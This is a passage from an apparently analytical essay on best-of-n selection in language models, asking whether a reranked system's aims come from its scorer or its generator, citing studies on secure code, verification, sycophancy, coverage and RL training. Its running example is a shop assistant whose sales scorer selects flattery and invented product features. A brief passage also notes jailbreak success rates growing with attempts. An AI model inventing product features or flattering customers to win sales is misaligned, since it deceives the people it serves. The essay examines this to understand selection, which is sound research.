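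This comes close to changing a scorer's preferences while leaving its ability alone. Comparisons between separately trained scorers usually mix the two. In *RewardBench 2*, 113 reward models each chose from the same 16 candidates by one generator, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. That mostly reflects skill at recognising good answers. But reward models also differ in their values, partly because they inherit some from their base language models, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports.

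### Selecting for secure code

Security is a useful test because programs can measure it. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) used 25 Python tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether code works and whether it avoids a particular security flaw. Four generators each wrote eight candidates per task. The system discarded candidates that failed to parse, import or run, and scored the rest by combining test results, automatic code analysis and ratings from language models.

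| Generator | Safety, first draft | Safety, selected | Correct and safe, first draft | Correct and safe, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.630 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.529 | 0.639 |
| Codestral-22B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.662 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.762 | 0.775 |

The largest gain in safety, 0.28 for Qwen3-Coder, is partly due to how Ramesh and Huang count withheld answers. When every candidate fails the initial checks, the system returns nothing, and they count this as safe. This happened on 16% of Qwen3-Coder's tasks, so it could account for up to 0.16 of the gain. The combined measure counts a withheld answer as a failure, and it still rose by 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.013 for Qwen2.5-Coder, whose first draft was already strong.

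Qwen2.5-Coder's gain was probably small because its pools contained few candidates much better than the first draft. The scorer is unlikely to be the cause. It relied partly on results from the benchmark's own functionality and security tests, which also supplied the final measures, so it had close to the best information possible.

The generator's own confidence was a poor substitute for this scorer. When Ramesh and Huang picked the candidate that the generator gave the highest average log probability per token, three of the four generators did worse on the combined measure than with their first draft. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports a similar comparison on the same benchmark with pools of 20 candidates. Ranking by likelihood gave the worst results, and a reward model trained to judge code security gave the best for both correctness and security.

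### One scorer, different generators

Within each column of the table, the generator changes and the scoring method stays the same. The best and worst generators differ by 0.233 on the combined measure in the first drafts and by 0.136 after selection. Selection narrowed the gap between generators, but a clear difference remained.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such swaps. It used 15 language models both as generators and as scorers. Each generator wrote 64 solutions to each of several thousand problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. A scorer then worked through each solution and judged it correct or incorrect. The researchers kept the solutions the scorer accepted, or all 64 if it accepted none, and measured what share were right. This share equals the expected accuracy of best-of-64 when the scorer gives each solution a 1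 or 0 and ties are broken at random.

With GPT-4o as the scorer, the performance gap between two generators, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, shrank by 75.7%, from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. This was on 181 fairly easy maths problems, which the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Across whole subject areas, selection usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak generator and a strong one. A good scorer can therefore make up for much of a generator's weakness, though usually less than it did on these 181 problems.

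Changing the generator also changed how well the same scorer worked. As a scorer, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contain contradictions or other visible slips, while those from strong generators tend to follow consistently from an early mistake and so look correct.

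The consequences can be large. If a generator is right with probability p, and the scorer accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then in a large pool

accuracy after selection = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose two generators are both right 60% of the time, and the scorer accepts 90% of the right answers from each. If the scorer rejects 68% of the first generator's wrong answers, selection raises accuracy to 81%. If it rejects 17% of the second generator's wrong answers, accuracy rises only to 62%. In practice, strong generators are right more often before selection, so they may still be more accurate after it.

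A stronger scorer doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as scorers. They found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators, and that neither scorer added much in those cases.

These experiments measure accuracy, not values. The researchers wanted correct answers from the generators and correct verdicts from the scorers, so the experiments didn't test which part's goals would prevail in a conflict. A wrong solution to a maths problem isn't evidence that its generator had a different goal. The experiments do show that a scorer's influence depends on the generator it works with, which matters for the argument that the goals belong to the scorer.

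### The argument from redirection

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Swapping the scorer, with the generator held fixed, redirects the system's output.
2. Whatever redirects a system's output is its objective.
3. So the system's objective is the scorer's.

The experiments on sycophancy support the first premise, but it isn't true of every swap. A new scorer with different priorities changes the output only if it ranks a different candidate in the pool first. Ramesh and Huang had a language model choose how much weight to give each component of the score for each task. Weighting the components equally made almost no difference to the results, and removing the penalties for security risks made no difference on the four code generators. Once the broken candidates were gone, the others scored too similarly for new weights to change the winner. In an experiment with plans for a robot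 arm, one generator wrote identical plans in 13 of 15 scenes, and every selection method got the same results.

The second premise has a bigger problem, because swapping the generator also redirects the output. Suppose the shop keeps its sales scorer and its four drafts per message but buys a new generator, which writes 10% plain answers, 30% flattery, 50% recommendations of a more expensive model and 10% invented features. With the old generator, the assistant flattered in 53% of replies and recommended a more expensive model in 30%. With the new one, it flatters in under 3% and recommends a more expensive model in 63%. By the second premise, the objective therefore belongs to the generator as well. It also belongs to the customer, since a different message would change the reply too. The premise assigns the objective to everything that affects the output, so it gives no reason to favour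 the scorer.

A defender of the scorer could require, more specifically, that the part move the output in the same direction whatever it is paired with. The scorer meets this requirement because, with any generator, picking the highest-scoring of n drafts either raises the chance of beating a given score or leaves it unchanged. The ideal scorer for a given purpose is also the same for every generator, since a scorer that ranks all outputs correctly picks the best candidate in any pool. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this for best-of-n and shows that it fails for reinforcement learning, where a perfectly accurate reward model can produce worse results than a less accurate one.

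The scorer also makes the system adapt when someone blocks its usual method, as one would expect of a system with a goal. With 100 drafts from its original generator, the shop's assistant invents a feature in 63% of replies. If the owner stops the generator from inventing features, the assistant recommends a more expensive model in more than 99.9% of replies, because the scorer rates that as the next-best way to make a sale. In place of the inventions, the generator by itself would have given mostly plain answers.

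This version of the argument is much better, but it shows only that selection serves the scorer's objective. The system may still have other aims that selection fails to remove. The generator that Sharma and colleagues prompted to be sycophantic had such an aim, in the sense that its instructions gave it one. Even after an oracle that always prefers the truth had chosen from 4,096 drafts, about a quarter of the replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. It would be odd to say that this sycophancy came from the oracle.

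### Does the scorer explain the change and the generator the baseline?

One natural reply is that the generator explains how the system would behave with a single draft, and the scorer explains how selecting among drafts changes that behaviour. This fits how people usually run the experiments, since they can switch off the scorer and still have a working system, but a scorer alone produces nothing.

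A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, lets us check this division. It builds on the multiplier for best-of-n without ties, n × Q^(n−1). Because that multiplier averages 1 over the generator's drafts, the change in a trait's average is a covariance:

change in the trait = n × Cov(trait, Q^(n−1))

The covariance is positive if drafts with more of the trait tend to rank higher. Both the covariance and Q refer to the generator's own drafts, so the change from the baseline also depends on the generator.

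For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = n × p × (1 − p) × gap

where p is the share of drafts with the trait, and the gap is the difference in average Q^(n−1) between drafts with and without it. For the same gap, the change is nearly 13 times as large when half the drafts have the trait as when 2% do. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy in models trained with human feedback: if a model is confident in what it knows whatever the user believes, there is little variation for training to amplify.

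Swapping the generator can even reverse the direction of the change that reranking produces. The shop's old and new generators both flatter in 30% of single drafts, and the scorer is the same. When the scorer picks from four drafts, flattery rises by 23 percentage points with the old generator and falls by 27 with the new one. This happens because the scorer ranks flattery above plain answers, which the old generator mostly writes, but below recommendations and inventions, which the new one mostly writes. Whether this scorer favours flattery therefore depends on the alternatives.

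Shapira and colleagues argue that optimising for a reward can amplify a bias but can't create one, so the source of increased sycophancy must lie in the reward. This argument is reasonable when the generator is fixed and the choice is between agreeing with a false claim and correcting it, because a scorer that tends to rank agreement higher will increase agreement. The argument is weaker for a trait in the middle of a longer ranking, like flattery in the shop.

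In the sycophancy experiments, best-of-n with the ordinary scorer made the system less likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems, but Claude 2 repeated them more often as Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning against the same scorer. The starting model, the prompts and the method all differed, so we can't attribute the reversal to the generator alone. It does show that knowing the scorer isn't enough to predict even whether the system will repeat these mistakes more or less often.

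A narrower division of roles is more defensible. The scorer determines which drafts rank higher, and selection never lowers the average score quantile. The generator determines which traits go with a high score among its drafts, and so which traits users see more of. The shop's scorer does explain the direction of change in sales, but explaining the change in flattery requires both the scorer and the generator.

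### Averaging is not selecting

A system that draws many drafts may be more consistent than its generator, depending on what it does with them. Consistency is part of what we mean by having a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, how far its average answer lies from the right one, and variance, how much its answers scatter around their average. The paper associates bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with failures that serve no goal.

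Researchers drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of GPQA's science questions. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averages of 16 answers had one-sixteenth the variance of single answers. The bias did not change, so averaging made the generator's answers steadier without correcting its consistent errors.

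Selecting by score shifts outputs, on average, towards whatever the scorer favours, and it reduces variance much more slowly than averaging does. If scores follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the average of 16 scores has a variance of 0.06, while the highest of 16 has a variance of about 0.30. For 100 scores, the figures are 0.01 and about 0.18.

Choosing the best of many drafts hardly makes a trait more consistent if the trait is only weakly correlated with the score. Reply length in the shop has a correlation of 0.3 with the score and a standard deviation of 40 words among single drafts. The length of the best of 100 drafts still has a standard deviation of more than 38 words, whereas the average length of 100 drafts would have a standard deviation of 4 words.

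Selection can also make a system less consistent than its generator. A majority vote, in which the most common kind of draft wins, is the closest equivalent to averaging for the shop's four kinds of reply. With 69 drafts from the original generator, a vote would return a plain answer more than 99% of the time. Given the same drafts, the sales scorer picks a reply with an invented feature about half the time and one that recommends a more expensive model in nearly all the other cases.

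## Which candidates the generator offers and how varied they are

A majority vote and a sales scorer can choose quite different replies from the same 69 drafts, but neither can choose a reply that isn't among them. The availability argument for attributing the system's goals to the generator starts from this fact. A scorer could rank any text, but only its ranking of the drafts in the pool affects what the system does. Two scorers that rank the generator's likely drafts the same way therefore produce the same behaviour, even if they disagree about all other text.

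How much this argument proves depends on why a reply is missing. The generator may be unable to produce it, or may produce it so rarely that it is unlikely to appear among n drafts.

### Impossible drafts and rare drafts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally gives every possible token some probability. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that it would therefore produce any answer if given unlimited samples. This is little help in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a program choosing tokens uniformly at random would also find the right answer eventually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would write a particular 50-token reply once in 10²⁵⁰ attempts on average.

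Some drafts are impossible, often because of a setting. With top-p sampling, the generator keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least p, and never writes the others. Yue and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95. Suppose the shop's generator chose the kind of reply in a single step with this setting. Plain answers and flattery make up 90% of its drafts, and recommendations of a more expensive model bring the total to 99%, so the generator would keep those three kinds and drop replies that invent a feature. The scorer would still rank invention highest, but the assistant would never invent a feature, however many drafts it generated.

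Sampling alone can't distinguish a rare draft from an impossible one. After n attempts with no successes, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Brown and colleagues found that no Pythia model solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. For any one problem, a success rate above about one in 3,300 is therefore unlikely, but the true rate could be one in a million or zero.

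The distinction between an unlikely draft and an impossible one matters when the selection rule changes. Beirami and colleagues analyse a rule that keeps drawing drafts until one scores above a threshold or matches it. If the shop's assistant stopped only when a draft contained an invented feature, it would need 100 drafts on average, and every reply would contain an invention. Picking the best of 100 drafts produces one in 63% of replies. If the probability of an invention were zero, the assistant using the threshold rule would never stop drafting.

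### How much coverage is enough

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) work out how well a generator must cover good answers for best-of-n to succeed. They compare the generator with a target, meaning any way of answering that does well at the task. For the shop, the target might be its best salesperson. Their measure, the coverage profile, is the share of the target's answers that the target gives at least M times as often as the generator does. A high value means poor coverage.

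Suppose that 5% of the salesperson's replies are ones she writes at least M = 100 times as often as the generator does. The paper proves that if the scorer measures success perfectly, 2M × log(1/ε) drafts are enough to bring the system's success rate to within 5% + ε of hers. With ε = 1%, 921 drafts leave a shortfall of at most six percentage points.

Conversely, a second theorem shows that with only 50 drafts, the same 5% guarantees a task on which the system falls at least 2.5 points short of the salesperson. The proof uses the least favourable task, in which the only successful replies are those she writes at least 100 times as often as the generator does. Picking from 50 drafts makes such replies at most 50 times as likely as in a single draft, so the system produces them at most half as often as she does.

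Good coverage is therefore sufficient for best-of-n with a perfect scorer, but it is necessary only if the guarantee must hold for every possible scorer. A shop with one scorer may do well even if its generator rarely writes like the salesperson, because other replies may sell just as well. This weakens the availability argument a little, because a gap in the generator's candidates limits the system only if the scorer would have chosen something from that gap.

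Developers usually judge a language model by how well it predicts text on average, which is a poor guide to coverage. In the paper's experiments, small models learned to find paths through graphs, and their coverage sometimes got worse while their average fit to the training data kept improving. As a simpler example, suppose one reply in 1,000 contains an apology, and a model trained on 500 replies copies the frequencies in them. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 contains an apology, in which case the model gives apologies a probability of zero. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's is then infinite, although the model is missing only 0.1% of what it should be able to write.

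### How coverage grows with more attempts

Coverage is the share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which many papers call pass@k. Brown and colleagues measured it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the maths problems in MATH. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. At the time, the best single-attempt system fixed 43%.

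Those models are long out of date, but developers still rely on repeated attempts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model had to search across many candidate proofs to disprove an 80-year-old geometry conjecture in 2026.

Extra attempts sometimes make up for a weaker generator. For the same amount of computation, Brown and colleagues got higher coverage from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 than from the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of maths problems. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always better. Coverage is an upper limit on what a scorer can achieve. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the smaller Llama's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. By then the candidates usually included the right answer, so a lack of right answers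 was no longer the main obstacle.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a power law in the number of attempts. This is odd, because the chance of failing k times in a row on a problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the power law to the mix of problems. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with a 50% success rate would have only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. The average falls more slowly because it increasingly reflects the few problems that the model almost never solves.

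They prove that, under mild conditions, the logarithm of coverage approaches zero like k^(−b) exactly when the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). If b is 0.3, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many attempts. They also explain why, in an experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content), attacks on one Llama 3 model succeeded faster than any power law predicts. Every harmful request worked within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

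The shop's figures need the same correction, because they were calculated as if every message drew the same mix of drafts. Suppose instead that the generator invents a feature in 2% of drafts for half the messages and in none for the other half. The overall share is still 1%. With 69 drafts per message, the assistant would invent a feature in 38% of replies, compared with 50% if all messages were alike. With 1,000 drafts, it would do so in 50% of replies, compared with nearly 100%. A habit's average frequency among drafts is therefore not enough to predict how often a reranked system will show it.

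Schaeffer and colleagues use a fitted distribution of success rates to predict the power law's exponent from far fewer samples, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to predict coverage beyond the number of attempts actually made. Both must assume a shape for the part of the distribution where success rates are too close to zero to measure. They can forecast how many unsolved problems the generator would solve with more attempts, but only as far as that assumption holds.

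### How little variety limits selection

Coverage is how often the generator writes the outputs someone is looking for. Diversity is how much its outputs for one prompt differ, and it limits how much any scorer can change what the system returns. In Beirami and colleagues' example with two equally likely outputs, the system returns the lower-scoring one only if all n drafts are that output, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. It returns the higher-scoring output 94% of the time with four drafts and 99.9% with ten, so adding more drafts after that changes almost nothing.

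As noted earlier, the KL divergence from the generator cannot exceed log 2. The win rate against a fresh draft cannot exceed 75%, because even if the system always returns the preferred output, half of the fresh drafts will be that same output, and a tie counts as half a win. If no outputs tied, the limit would be 100%.

More generally, if the output the scorer ranks highest makes up a share p of drafts, the win rate approaches 1 − p/2 and the KL divergence approaches log(1/p) as n grows. For the shop, where 1% of drafts invent a feature, the win rate approaches 99.5%. Selection can therefore shift the output further when the generator's drafts are varied than when they are mostly alike, but it needs more drafts to do so. Beirami and colleagues find that, with L equally likely outputs, the divergence levels off when n is around L.

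A system's behavior can stop changing as the number of drafts, n, increases, then change again at a much larger n. In another of the paper's examples, the generator has five possible outputs. The one that the scorer ranks highest appears once in 10,000 drafts, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence levels off early, close to log 4, while the system keeps returning the best of the four common outputs. It rises again when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. An engineer who tested the system with up to 100 drafts might reasonably conclude that more drafts would not increase the scorer's influence.

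Real prompts also differ in how much variety they allow. When Beirami and colleagues tried a Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the usual KL formula already gave far too high a value at about 20 drafts, because the model kept giving the same answer. The scorer must also be able to use the variety. If it predicts sales only from the kind of reply, it will give a million wordings of a plain answer the same score.

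### Temperature

The simplest way to change a generator's diversity is to change its temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 favour the likeliest tokens, and temperatures above 1 even out the differences. The table shows the effect on the shop's drafts, again treating the kind of reply as a single choice. (Real models apply the temperature to each token, so the effect on whole replies is harder to predict.)

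| Temperature | Plain answer | Flatters the customer | Recommends a dearer model | Invents a product feature | Drafts needed to invent in half of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73.6% | 23.2% | 3.1% | 0.08% | 866 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 69 |
| 1.5 | 50.6% | 31.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 21 |

Changing this number affects how often the assistant invents features as much as multiplying or dividing the number of drafts many times over, even though the generator's weights and the scorer stay the same. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. If the shop did the same, plain answers and flattery would make up 97% of drafts before the top-p cutoff. That is more than 95%, so the generator would drop the other two kinds. With many drafts, the assistant would then flatter every customer, even though its scorer ranks both of the dropped kinds higher.

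### What training does to the pool

Training affects how varied a generator's candidates are. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

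A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to school-level problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one correct answer rested on valid reasoning. They also found that the original model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that training had selected from what the original model could already do. On this account, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to favor some of the answers it could already produce, much as a scorer favors some of the candidates in a pool.

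Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original model's, measured by entropy. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, worked much better and raised coverage at every number of attempts they tested. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that this is because distillation shows the model attempts from elsewhere, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning mainly reweights attempts the model itself has sampled.

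Coverage also often falls in later experiments, but interpretations of this differ. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised its single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its coverage with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Broke & Why* concludes that this kind of training doesn't expand what a model can do, which is a strong claim to base on one trained model. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that coverage with 1,024 attempts rose early in training a trillion-parameter model and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing.

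Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains. They followed the problems that an original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The gains are less certain than they look, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The paper analyzes this sampling noise.

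Their explanation is that most training effort goes to problems the model can already solve. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and at that rate the chance of 256 failures in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage with 256 attempts, but it still makes the model repeat its most common solutions more often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

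Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised coverage above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A less extreme version matched or exceeded the original model's coverage on all four benchmarks tested. Its most striking result, a rise from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, amounts to three more problems out of 30, and all the main experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters. The results still give good reason to think that the loss of variety comes from how developers usually apply reinforcement learning and isn't inevitable. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the compatible view that training sharpens selection where the original model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

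Hayes and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with evolution strategies. This method tests many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and moves the original's weights towards the changes that worked best. It rewards weights that still perform well after random changes, which reduces the pressure to concentrate on one solution. The table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A gained problem is one that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and a lost problem is the reverse.

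| Benchmark | Gained, evolution strategies | Lost, evolution strategies | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Evolution strategies gained more problems than they lost on every benchmark, while reinforcement learning lost more than it gained. On over a quarter of the problems that reinforcement learning lost, the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time, so a scorer would have had no alternative to pick. The reinforcement-learning models came from other teams, so their training may have differed in more than the method. Cognizant AI Lab's *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), the same team's summary of its work, adds that the two methods performed about equally well for some combinations of model and benchmark.

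Which generator is better depends on the number of drafts. Suppose that one generator always solves half of all problems and never solves the others. A second can solve 80% of problems, but each draft has only a one-in-ten chance of success on those problems. With one draft, the first generator is much better, solving 50% of problems while the second solves 8%. With ten drafts and a perfect scorer to choose among them, the second is slightly better, solving 52% while the first still solves 50%.

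These experiments measure correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to behaviour that a developer wants to prevent. The company that supplies the shop's generator could train it to invent features less often, in one draft in 100,000 instead of one in 100. The assistant would then invent features in only 0.1% of replies, even with 100 drafts and the same sales scorer. A supplier can therefore limit what its customers' scorers can select by narrowing what the generator produces.

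### Adding a second generator

Drawing some of the drafts from a different model can also widen the pool. According to Iyengar, whether this raises coverage for a fixed number of drafts depends on how the second model performs on the problems that the first still fails after all its attempts. The second model's average performance can therefore be misleading.

Suppose generator A succeeds 30% of the time on half of all problems and 1% of the time on the other half. Ten drafts from A include a correct one for 53% of problems. Replacing five of them with drafts from generator B, which has the same two success rates, leaves this share at 53% if the same problems are hard for both, but raises it to 84% if A's hard problems are B's easy ones. Even a much weaker generator can help. If B instead succeeds 10% of the time on A's hard problems and never on the others, its average success rate is 5%,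 compared with A's 15.5%, but replacing five of A's drafts with B's still raises the share to 64%.

Models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between two models' success rates. Iyengar also proved that, in a standard statistical model of such dependence, the gain from an even mixture never increases as the correlation rises. Models from different companies may therefore add less variety than their number suggests.

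Mixing generators also lets the scorer influence traits it doesn't measure, such as tone. Suppose the shop takes two drafts from its original generator and two from the new one described earlier, which recommends a more expensive model in half its drafts. The new generator's better draft scores higher than the original's in 77% of pools and lower in only 5%. If the new generator writes casually 80% of the time and the original 20%, half of all drafts will be casual, but at least two-thirds of the assistant's replies will be, because the scorer selects the new generator's drafts more often.

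### Building on earlier winners

The most serious objection to the availability argument is that it assumes the generator's distribution is fixed. Many systems use the winners of one round to produce the candidates for the next, so the scorer affects what the generator offers.

During training, Sessa and colleagues teach a generator to imitate its own best-of-n winners, then draw new candidates from it and repeat the process. Reranking twice multiplies the pool sizes, so m ideal rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^m.

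With four drafts per prompt, five rounds of training are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 drafts, and ten rounds to picking the best of about a million. If a behaviour appeared in one in a million of the shop's generator's drafts, and the scorer ranked it above everything else, ordinary best-of-4 would show it in 0.0004% of replies. After ten ideal rounds of training, it would appear in 65% of single drafts. The limit on how far selection can amplify a behaviour applies to each round separately, so repeated rounds can completely change how the generator behaves.

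Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because a generator can't imitate a winning draft that it never produced. If a round uses 10,000 messages with four drafts each, a behaviour that occurs in one draft in a million has a 96% chance of never appearing. The generator might still move towards that behaviour through related drafts, but the formula alone doesn't show that it will. Even in ideal training, a draft that starts with zero probability still has zero probability after any number of rounds.

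Revising the highest-scoring drafts can produce programs that the generator would almost never write from scratch. Suppose that a good program needs six improvements in sequence, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a draft. A generator that starts from scratch needs all six at once, which happens about once in a trillion drafts. If the score rises with each improvement and the generator continues from the best program so far, the search takes about 600 drafts on average. If the scorer rewards only the finished program, the scores don't show which drafts to build on, and the search is no better than starting from scratch.

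Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) keeps a store of programs with their scores, puts some of the high-scoring ones into a language model's prompt, asks for an improved version, and runs the result to score it. The model's weights never change, but the programs in its prompt do, so its drafts move towards whatever scores well. FunSearch's developers also tried StarCoder, a different language model, and reported that the choice of model made little difference to their results, provided that it had been trained on enough code. In DeepMind's tests of AlphaEvolve (2025), a more capable successor, results got worse when the system stopped building on earlier programs or when it used only a small language model.

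In these systems, the evaluator sets the direction of the search, and it would be strange to attribute the final program's aim to a language model that developers can replace. The generator determines which steps the search can take from any given program. This still limits which candidates are available, but much less than if the generator had to produce the whole answer in one draft.

Repeated selection doesn't give the scorer control over traits it ignores. In the ideal version, 20% of the shop's replies would still be casual after any number of rounds. A search that builds on only a few winners can lose this mix. If every new draft copies the tone of one early winner, all later replies will be casual in about a fifth of runs and formal in the rest. The generator determines those odds, but chance determines which tone a particular shop's customers get.

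## What the score leaves undecided

Picking the best of n independent drafts leaves the shop's mix of tones unchanged for any n, which can be proved in a few lines. But a search that keeps building on one early winner can lose that mix by accident.

### Why ties keep the generator's proportions

Take all the outputs that share a certain score, and suppose that this turns out to be the highest score in the pool. Some number of drafts, k, have it. Each of the k is an independent draw from the generator, restricted to outputs with that score. The system picks one of them at random without regard to its content, and a random pick from several draws with the same distribution has that distribution too. This is true for every k and every n, so

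new probability of an output, given its score = old probability of that output, given its score

Selection changes how often each score comes up, but the generator determines how common other traits are among replies with the same score. So when the assistant drafts 1,000 replies instead of one, the share of the shop's replies that invent a feature rises from 1% to more than 99.9%, while the share that are formal stays at 80%.

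The proof requires a tie-break that ignores content. Taking the earliest of the tied drafts works because a draft's position is unrelated to its content, but taking the shortest amounts to adding a second scorer. If the shop generated 1,000 drafts and broke ties in favour of casual replies, 86% of its replies would be casual instead of 20%, because the pool would contain about ten inventions and at least one of them would usually be casual.

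The argument applies to any selection rule that uses only the scores, including taking the maximum, soft best-of-n, and accepting the first draft above a threshold. Gui and colleagues showed that most training methods aim for reweighted distributions, though real training only approximates them. The argument applies to these distributions too, because reweighting multiplies the probabilities of outputs with equal scores by the same factor.

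A trait that correlates with the score does shift, even if nobody meant to select for it. Suppose only half of the replies with an invented feature are formal, perhaps because the generator writes its wilder sales pitches in a chatty style, while the other kinds are still 80% formal. With one draft, 79.7% of the assistant's replies are formal. With 100 drafts the figure is 61%, and with 1,000 it is 50%. Tone still doesn't affect the score, but replies with invented features score higher, and those are more often casual than this generator's other replies.

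At any n, the share of formal replies is a weighted average of the shares at each score, so here it must stay between 50% and 80%. An auditor could estimate such a range by scoring a sample of ordinary drafts and checking how common the trait is at each score. The top scores would be the hardest to check, since few ordinary drafts reach them.

### Tests that only pass or fail

Scorers with only two possible values leave the most undecided. A set of unit tests, for instance, may return only pass or fail, so all passing programs tie. If any draft in the pool passes, the system returns a random one of the generator's passing drafts. As the pool grows, the system therefore approaches the generator conditioned on passing. If a quarter of drafts pass, a pool of 16 contains a passing draft 99% of the time, so a pool of 16,000 would produce nearly the same behaviour.

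Bayes' theorem gives the mix of traits at that point:

odds of a trait among passing drafts = odds among all drafts × (pass rate with the trait ÷ pass rate without it)

If programs with comments pass as often as programs without them, the ratio of their pass rates is 1, and the share of selected programs that have comments depends on the generator's habits. The number of drafts doesn't affect that share.

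Correctness is one such trait. The earlier formula for accuracy after selection holds only in a large pool, but Iyengar gives an exact one for any n. Here s is the chance that a draft passes, and a is the chance that it both passes and is correct. A pool of n drafts contains at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. By the result on ties, the submitted draft is then a random passing draft, which is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

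success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

This assumes that the system submits nothing when no draft passes, and that submitting nothing counts as a failure. In Iyengar's own proof, every candidate has a random arrival time, and the system submits the first passing candidate to arrive. The two approaches are equivalent for one generator, and Iyengar's also works for pools that mix several.

Suppose 30% of a generator's drafts are correct, and 90% of the correct drafts and 10% of the wrong ones pass the tests. Then the share of all drafts that are correct and pass is a = 0.27, and the share that pass is s = 0.34.

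| Drafts | Pool contains a correct draft | Submits a correct draft | Submits a wrong draft | Submits nothing |
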